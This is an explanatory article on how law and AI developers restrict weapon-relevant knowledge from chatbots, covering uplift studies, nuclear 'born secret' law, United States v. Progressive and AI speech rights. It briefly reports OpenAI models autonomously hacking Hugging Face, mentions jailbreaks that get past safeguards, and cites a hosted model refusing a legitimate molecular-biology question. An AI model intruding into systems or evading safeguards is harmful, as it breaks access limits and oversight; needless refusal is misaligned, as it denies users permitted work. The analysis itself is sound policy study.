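# Legal and technical restrictions on dangerous knowledge available through AI systems

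## What dangerous technical knowledge is and how much AI adds to it

Dangerous technical knowledge is information that materially helps someone build or use a weapon or carry out a destructive attack. Much of it has been in print for decades, in research papers, textbooks and declassified files. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on large collections of text that include much of this material, and they can explain it on request. Governments restrict such help by outlawing the spread of the information, and AI developers do so by building controls into their models and terms of access. Some proposals would also make the AI system itself legally responsible.

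How much any of these restrictions can achieve depends on how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available sources. Researchers call that difference uplift. They have measured it repeatedly, and the results differ considerably between written tests and laboratory experiments.

### The fields

The word "materially" in the definition above excludes sources like a school chemistry book, which could teach a would-be poisoner something but whose removal would stop nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term is "information hazard", the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argued that nobody can draw up a timeless list of such information, because what counts as too dangerous to share changes with the period, the culture and the ethical standpoint. He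 also ranked the forms in which technical work circulates, from a bare idea through papers and code to a ready-made product. Forms later in this ranking take less skill to use.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, four of the main fields of dangerous knowledge, are usually grouped under the abbreviation CBRN. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, gives working definitions. Chemical weapons harm through the toxic effect of a substance on the body, and biological weapons through living organisms or the toxins they make. A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon releases the energy of fission or fusion. CBRN doesn't include conventional explosives, but University of Cambridge researchers found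 that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

Cyberattacks differ from the other threats because the weapon is code. An AI system that can write and run the code supplies the means along with the knowledge, without a laboratory or supplier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, as The Irish Times reported. Because the weapon is code, a jump in cyber capability is also easy to detect on a computer. Detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments" with real cells and liquids, in the words of Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. Most of the evidence below concerns biology, because the size of the uplift is most disputed there.

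### Dual use and tacit knowledge

Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times that the information that goes into a biological weapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Restricting information by topic will therefore block vaccine researchers as well as people who intend harm.

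Dual-use equipment and materials for biology are openly sold, but that does not mean biological weapons are easy to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, says in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that assuming otherwise is a mistake carried over from nuclear weapons, where access to material and technology is the obstacle. She argues that this assumption distracts from the barrier that matters in biology.

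That barrier is largely tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* uses the example of the pipette, a precise eye dropper that biologists use to move small amounts of liquid. Using one correctly depends on the position of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the hand and even the humidity of the room, and students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right. Olvera argues that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding the information, but much less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

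The line between written and tacit knowledge is not always clear. Some of what an experienced virologist knows, such as why a cell culture died on the third day, isn't in textbooks, but the virologist can easily explain it when asked the right question.

### What an AI system does that a library does not

A chatbot can put scattered facts together, which a library leaves to the reader. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Götting describes a stark difference between typing a question to get all the information assembled and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. Götting was answering early sceptics, who held that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find anyway.

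Unlike a library, a chatbot can also adapt its explanation to the reader. A user can describe their equipment and budget, say which word in the last answer they didn't understand, and get a revised explanation. When an attempt fails, the user can describe the failure or upload a photograph of it and ask what went wrong. This is the closest a chatbot comes to a human mentor's job, and on paper the models do it well. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It also found that models could write experimental protocols that later proved feasible in a wet lab.

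Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability that is attributable to the model, relative to public tools alone. Measuring uplift therefore requires a baseline without AI, which gets harder to create each year because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Experimenters have to disable or block these summaries so that the control group has tools similar to those of an ordinary internet user in 2022.

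### Evidence from written tasks

The best-known measure is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, many with images. For each question, the person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list, and a partly right selection earns no credit. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. By 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

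Published scores are not all based on the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for a November 2026 model, says the full benchmark has 279 questions but covers only the 107 that need no image. It describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish.

A model's high score when tested alone does not show how well a beginner would do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested this with tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people with no science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and programming experience but little biology, typically did one coding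 task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from the first half of 2025, mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. On a companion test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, 32.5% against 25.3%. Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. But the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is nearer three and a half times. The effect is still large, though the estimate depends on a small number of people, since ten participants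 answered all the written questions.

One task set, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit from AI, and the group without it did slightly better (58.2% against 53.4%). The experimenters had given every participant the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants needing mainly to read rather than search. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other task sets came from finding and assembling information. The virology result is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions had an accidental omission and the models refused some requests.

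Gupta and colleagues tested whole attack plans rather than quiz answers, across all four CBRN fields. They recruited 527 people with limited training and gave them a fictional attacker's biography, a weapon agent, a target and a budget. Some planned with only a search engine, some used a then-unreleased Amazon model, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The bar for "material" uplift was high. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

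Only the radiological field exceeded the threshold. The graders judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, so a model can give expert-quality explanations without providing material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content moderation, and in repeat tests no field exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the graders' estimates of success are educated guesses.

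### Evidence from the laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests, but nobody knew whether they could help a beginner do laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained that this uncertainty led to the largest laboratory trial so far. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had compared complete beginners using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with others using the internet alone, on a single protocol. The non-profit Active Site then ran the full randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

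The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus. Staff gave everyone safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Participants had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, initially the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation. The developers' safety classifiers were off for the trial. These are separate AI systems that block dangerous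 requests and answers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group tended to do better on single tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

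"No significant uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On these estimates, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models and users tested.

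The UK institute sounds more alarmed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that beginners in the institute's internal studies managed difficult laboratory work with help from a language model. This is compatible with Active Site's trial, in which novices also succeeded with AI, but slightly more succeeded without it. Without a control group, a success rate can't show how much the AI helped.

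### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

Part of the explanation seems to be that the models could provide the biological information, but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, to apply it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading a paragraph about it.

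But much of the loss happens before any laboratory work begins. In the Scale AI study, novices with AI scored 27.7% on the virology test, which involved no laboratory work. That was more than a third below the 43.8% that o3, one of the models available to them, had scored unaided. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner does not know which details are relevant and cannot recognise a wrong reply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it as a paradox that the people who need the model's help are the ones who cannot tell when its advice is bad.

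In the summer of 2025 the AI's advice was often bad. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on one step done entirely on a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join. The original analysis had credited 56 of 60 participants in the AI group with the right choice, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used wrong ones. Only 29 began the lab work with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The rest of the group would probably have succeeded less often even with a workable combination and method, since people who got the computer step right may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the result suggests that a good part of the failure came from the advice rather than from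 participants' lab work.

Keeping cells alive is a classic example of tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. The models did worst on the DNA task, which required analysing sequences, a skill that software should be good at and that improves from one model to the next. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' serious mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to current models. Hindustan Times reports that Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

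It may also be a poor guide to the users who matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level experts work faster and write better protocols for complex virology than peers who had only the internet, though every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The decisive test will never take place, because making the components of a biological weapon to prove uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

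The value of restricting information depends on how many of the steps in building a weapon AI makes easier. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argued that a weapon needs many steps to succeed in sequence, and that seven steps with an even chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. On that view, providing or withholding help with a few steps makes little difference, as long as the other steps stay as hard as before. But if AI multiplied the chance of success at all seven steps by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' central estimate, each step would go from 50% to 71%, and the overall chance from under 1% to about 9%. Modest help at every step would therefore compound, and so would the effect of withholding it. This calculation is not a forecast, because the estimate is uncertain and the trial left out obtaining materials, large-scale production and delivery.

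Withholding answers is least effective against beginners who mainly lack equipment or manual skill, and most effective against people who mainly lack accurate advice. The second group is probably growing as AI models improve.

### Where a restriction can act

Information passes through several stages between a discovery and an attack, and a restriction can act at each one. The first is publication, where a government or a journal can keep a finding out of print, though this works only until the first copy leaks. The second is the training data, the text a model learns from. A developer can leave dangerous documents out of it so that the model never learns their contents.

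Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Developers can offer a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is used over the internet. They can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and so run and alter.

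The provider of a hosted model can restrict its answers by training the model to decline or by running a safety classifier alongside it, although users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. The provider can also restrict capabilities by user through trusted access, which gives vetted people capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. The developer loses both controls once the weights are public. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the blog bede.im, a researcher described putting a question about processing clinical samples to six models. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5 declined on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered, and an expert colleague gave the best of their answers 85%. This was only one question marked by one person, but it shows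 a legitimate user being refused an answer that anyone could get elsewhere.

The last point of control is the physical materials. In November 2026, the White House told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Cyberattacks have no equivalent point of control. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND researchers warn that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining access restrictions, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and measures to deter and respond to it.

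Legal bans apply mainly to the published source and the people who pass the information on. They forbid disclosure or punish it afterwards, and they apply even to people who have never used an AI system. Built-in controls apply to the training data, the weights, the answer and the user. They work without a court and before any harm occurs, but only while the developer controls the model. Legal personhood is the status of holding legal rights or duties in one's own name, as people and companies do. Proposals to extend it to AI systems would change who is legally responsible for harm after someone has obtained the knowledge, but would not restrict the knowledge at any of these points.

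## Making information secret by law

American law protects most government secrets document by document, but it covers nuclear weapons as a whole subject. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about how these weapons work is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has no connection with the government and has never seen classified material. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. No other American law comes so close to banning a kind of knowledge outright, so it is the obvious law to try applying to an AI system that gives out such information.

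### Restricted Data

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or where they found it.

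Read literally, the legal definition of Restricted Data would make most of a nuclear engineering degree secret, but the Department of Energy, which runs the system, has declassified a great deal. Its rules presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified, and that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition is treated as classified until the department's director of classification decides whether it should be. The director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists, and whether the public would benefit from seeing it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify the information.

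The rules for privately generated information are harder to reconcile with the phrase "born secret". Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information, and only in writing. The department must then announce the classification, without details, in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The written decision could either confirm that a private physicist's idea was Restricted Data from the start or make it secret for the first time. The words "all data" in the Act favour the first reading, but the regulation fits the second somewhat better.

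The regulations may also lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) attaches expiry dates to a batch of the department's regulations, including those on nuclear classification. The rule was due to take effect in July 2026 unless objections led to its withdrawal. The department can renew the classification regulations as often as it likes, for up to five years at a time. The Act itself has no expiry date.

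The main penalties are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Someone who had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way faces up to ten years and $50,000. Acquiring the data with the same intent also carries up to life in prison. A lesser offence in the U.S. Code applies to current and former government employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if they intend no harm. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

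Under the U.S. Code, when the department judges that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the violation. Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops the publication before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

Prosecutions are rare, partly because a trial can expose more information than the leak did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, notes that even cases involving Restricted Data are usually prosecuted under the Espionage Act. It gives the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, including nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage but not with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

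### Ordinary classification and patent secrecy

Other American secrets are classified under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which covers information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls. An official has to decide that the information needs protection and mark it accordingly, and the secrecy normally ends on a set date or event. Restricted Data, by contrast, is never declassified automatically. A leak doesn't declassify it either, although a sufficiently credible leak obliges the Department of Energy to consider declassifying it.

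The difference matters most outside the nuclear field, because biology, chemistry and computer security have no equivalent of Restricted Data. If a university biologist works out, without government money or data, how to make a virus more dangerous, an official cannot simply classify the finding.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a private inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret when a defence agency considers publication harmful to national security. The order lasts a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Mark and Scher trace the power back to a law of 1917. But the power depends on a patent application, so the patent office can't use it to stop an inventor who never applies from posting the invention online, or a chatbot from describing it to a user.

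### United States v. Progressive

Only one court has ruled directly on the born secret doctrine. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he read the public literature, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted to learn. From this he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped that explaining the bomb would involve the public in the debate about it.

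In February 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors declined, and on 8 March the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government conceded that some of the material was public. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin summarised the government's argument that public information can become classifiable when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The government also maintained that the article's core had never been published. The defence answered that any diligent person could find the material. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive it from an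 encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

Judge Robert Warren decided the case on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he couldn't find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to collect the public facts, such as telling relevant information from irrelevant and asking the right questions. Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that don't work, a harm that would now be called uplift to a state. He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a corps of scientists.

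This conflicted with the American hostility to prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had allowed prior restraint only in a few exceptional cases, such as to stop publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, to be blocked, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". His wording comes from a concurring opinion that one other justice joined, though Mark and Scher treat it as the Court's test. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Later courts have still used Stewart's wording, as Warren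 did.

Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. Those papers were historical, between three and twenty years old. The government had shown little risk from their publication beyond embarrassment. No statute had covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered bomb designs. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, because a court could later lift a mistaken injunction, while mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements and, after offering the two sides mediation, forbade publication of the restricted parts. According to an encyclopedia entry by Middle Tennessee State University, this is one of the few decisions in American history to have stopped a story by injunction.

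The weak point in Warren's reasoning is the word "immediate". He found immediate damage in the prospect that some country might build a hydrogen bomb sooner, which could take years and would depend on decisions that many other people had yet to make. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk. If a faster route to a weapon counts as immediate damage, much technical writing and many chatbot answers might qualify. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this problem in its brief to the court, suggesting that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish and that the public badly needed to discuss.

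The injunction held for six months. In that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's bomb laboratory. Warren ruled that the government had declassified them by mistake and that this didn't put them in the public domain. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, described his own deductions about the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, and the Justice Department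 announced the next year that it would not prosecute anyone.

As a result, no higher court ruled on whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional, and Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts. Because Warren found that some of the concepts weren't public, he also didn't have to decide whether the government can suppress a text in which every fact is public.

### A nuclear secret assembled by a model

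Suppose a chatbot trained only on public text gives a user a correct account of a weapon design that the government still treats as secret. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention an author, so it makes no difference that no human wrote the account. It is harder to say whether public facts can become secret when they are combined. The department's rules provide for classifying material by compilation, meaning because of what the pieces reveal together. Warren's remarks about Morland's skill support doing so here, since the chatbot has picked out the relevant facts for its user.

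Those remarks could also help the developer. Morland's article looked like a secret partly because so few people could have written it. If several models, some of them free to download, produce the same account on request, the information starts to seem "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", which counts against classifying it under the department's own criteria. The department could reply that it classified this design long ago and that a disclosure doesn't declassify it. That reply works for old secrets, but for a new idea, such as an enrichment method that no government scientist had thought of, the department would have to rely on the presumption that new nuclear information is classified, and probably on the Secretary's signature too.

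It is also unclear who, if anyone, has disclosed the data when an AI system outputs it. The Act punishes "whoever" communicates the data, and the department's definition of a person includes individuals, companies, institutions and governments but doesn't mention software. That leaves the company and the user as the ones who might have disclosed it.

Although the company runs the machine and transmits the answer, a prosecutor would have to prove that it meant to do harm, or had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that finds the answer in its logs weeks later, or never finds it, has a good defence. The defence is weaker if officials have already warned the company. Warren found that Morland and the editors had reason to believe publication would do harm, and by then the department had told the magazine so by telephone and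 in person. The lighter offence requires no harmful purpose. It covers contractors of any federal agency, which, read literally, includes AI companies that sell to the government. They would still have to communicate the data knowingly, and a $12,500 fine would not deter a large AI company.

A user who asks out of curiosity and keeps the answer private commits no crime under the section on acquiring Restricted Data, which requires intent to injure the country or help a foreign one. If the user posts the answer online, the user has disclosed it. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, the developer never sees the exchange. One could argue that the developer disclosed the secret earlier by releasing the weights, since the Act covers any "information involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. But nobody can read a bomb design directly from the weights, and if the model learned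 only from public text, the design may not have existed anywhere until the user asked for it.

An AI developer can't check its model's answers against secret designs it isn't allowed to see. Only people with a clearance can make the comparison, and the US Department of Energy's rules forbid them to comment on the accuracy of anything in the open literature, because a comment would confirm it. If the developer sends a worrying answer to the department, as *The Progressive* sent its draft, it can infer from the reaction whether the answer was right. In the 1979 case, scientists at Argonne complained to the Senate that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed Morland's design. One way round this is for officials with clearances to help build the filter, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic's classifier for nuclear questions.

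An injunction would be awkward too. Warren could forbid particular passages because he had the manuscript. An order against an AI provider would have to describe answers that don't exist yet, precisely enough for engineers to block them, without revealing the secret. This might be workable for a hosted model, since one company controls every copy. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model, the government would be too late to contain the information, as it was once the *Press Connection* had published.

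### Whether an AI answer is protected speech

All this applies only if the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers what a chatbot writes. If it doesn't, the government would not have to meet the prior restraint test and could forbid dangerous answers much as it forbids unsafe products. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question, and legal scholars disagree about it.

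Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment protects people who are trying to communicate something, and that no such person is behind an AI's answer. The model has no rights. Its developers built a system that can produce almost any text, and they neither choose nor know what it will tell a given user. The user asked the question but didn't write the answer. Salib also rejected the comparison with companies, whose right to political speech the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* (2010), because the Court reasoned that companies are associations of citizens, and a language model isn't.

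Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the other side in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), arguing largely from readers' right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign government that sent it had no First Amendment rights. Volokh has made the same point about the writings of the dead. The same reasoning seems to apply to information from a machine, even if the machine has no rights.

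Mark and Scher take a position between these two. They think courts will protect AI text as human speech amplified by a tool, but will not recognise the model as a speaker. A user who gets a model to write a pamphlet means to say something, even if the model words it badly, much as a painter speaks through a brush that is hard to control. Mark and Scher think speech requires someone who intends to communicate, and that a listener alone is not enough, because hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech.

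This works well for the pamphlet but less well for dangerous knowledge, because a person who asks how a weapon is made wants information and isn't trying to express anything. If intention is the test, the model's answer seems close to unprotected, as Salib concludes. If the reader's right is enough, the answer seems as protected as a page in a technical library. Mark and Scher treat weapon instructions from a model as speech, though it isn't obvious from their own reasoning whose speech it is.

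In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company in federal court in Florida after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The ruling gives Salib's side only limited support, because Conway left the question open and could have decided it the other way later in the case.

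The legal status of the model itself is a separate question. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence that the government required before he could publish an encryption program, and the courts that heard the case treated his source code as speech because researchers read and discuss it. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected. They think the weights probably aren't, since they instruct a machine and engineers don't discuss them one by one. The Bernstein rulings don't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court never took up the case. If Mark and Scher are right, the government has more freedom to restrict the release of a model than to restrict a paper explaining how someone built it.

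### Proposals to classify AI research or license models

Some proposals would apply nuclear-style secrecy to AI research. This would keep methods for building powerful AI secret, but would only indirectly protect the weapon information that a model might give out. Other proposals would require developers to get a government licence before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI. They consider both policies sound, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

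Classifying research wouldn't by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it. Under the Pentagon Papers ruling, the government would need a court order, and to get one it would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher observe that in 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done in tests, while AI had no comparable record of destruction. They wrote that before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but one intrusion at one company is still far less than the harm Warren had in mind. They conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

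In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, tried to extend nuclear-style secrecy to academic research on cryptography. Its director considered asking Congress for a law, concluded that this was politically hopeless, and settled for having researchers voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade and collapsed as businesses took up encryption and the field grew. AI research is already commercial and spread across many countries, which are roughly the conditions under which the cryptography arrangement failed.

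Courts are more likely to uphold a licensing requirement. They treat a licence requirement for speech as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Courts are more likely still to uphold a rule that applies regardless of what the speech is about. They have upheld several software restrictions because these target what the software does, including limits on computer files for making untraceable guns.

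However, a safety test that checks whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is plainly about content. If a court agrees, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof of an imminent attack. They think AI help with biological weapons would fit that precedent, but that some judges might find fears of losing control of AI too abstract. The precedent is narrower than they suggest, because the Court upheld a ban on working with named foreign groups and left independent speech alone. A developer that releases a model publicly isn't working with anyone in particular.

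The larger obstacle to licensing, on their account, is that no agency has been given the power to license AI models in general or to classify AI research. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to explicitly authorise any regulation of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence and is poorly suited to withholding a product, so Congress would have to pass a new one.

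It would also have to exempt the new agency from the usual rulemaking procedure. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If the agency wants to send developers a standard questionnaire, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days. Their total leaves out the White House budget office's own 60-day review, which would bring it to 268. Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency or for military matters, but judges read the emergency exception narrowly, and one struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the government had misused that exception.

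A secrecy law for AI research would be harder to enforce than the one for nuclear weapons research. Someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, but anyone can buy the computers needed to apply a better training method to smaller AI models.

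## Making it a crime to teach or hold weapon instructions

Most bomb-making instructions are already in print or online, so secrecy laws do little to restrict them. Criminal law can still punish people who share or keep them. The United States punishes people who teach others to make a weapon, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student is planning one. Britain also punishes people for having or viewing such instructions, even if they never meant to hurt anyone. When a chatbot gives the instructions, the user may be the only one with the intent or knowledge that a prosecutor must prove, which lawyers call the mental element, or mens rea.

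### The two offences in section 842(p)

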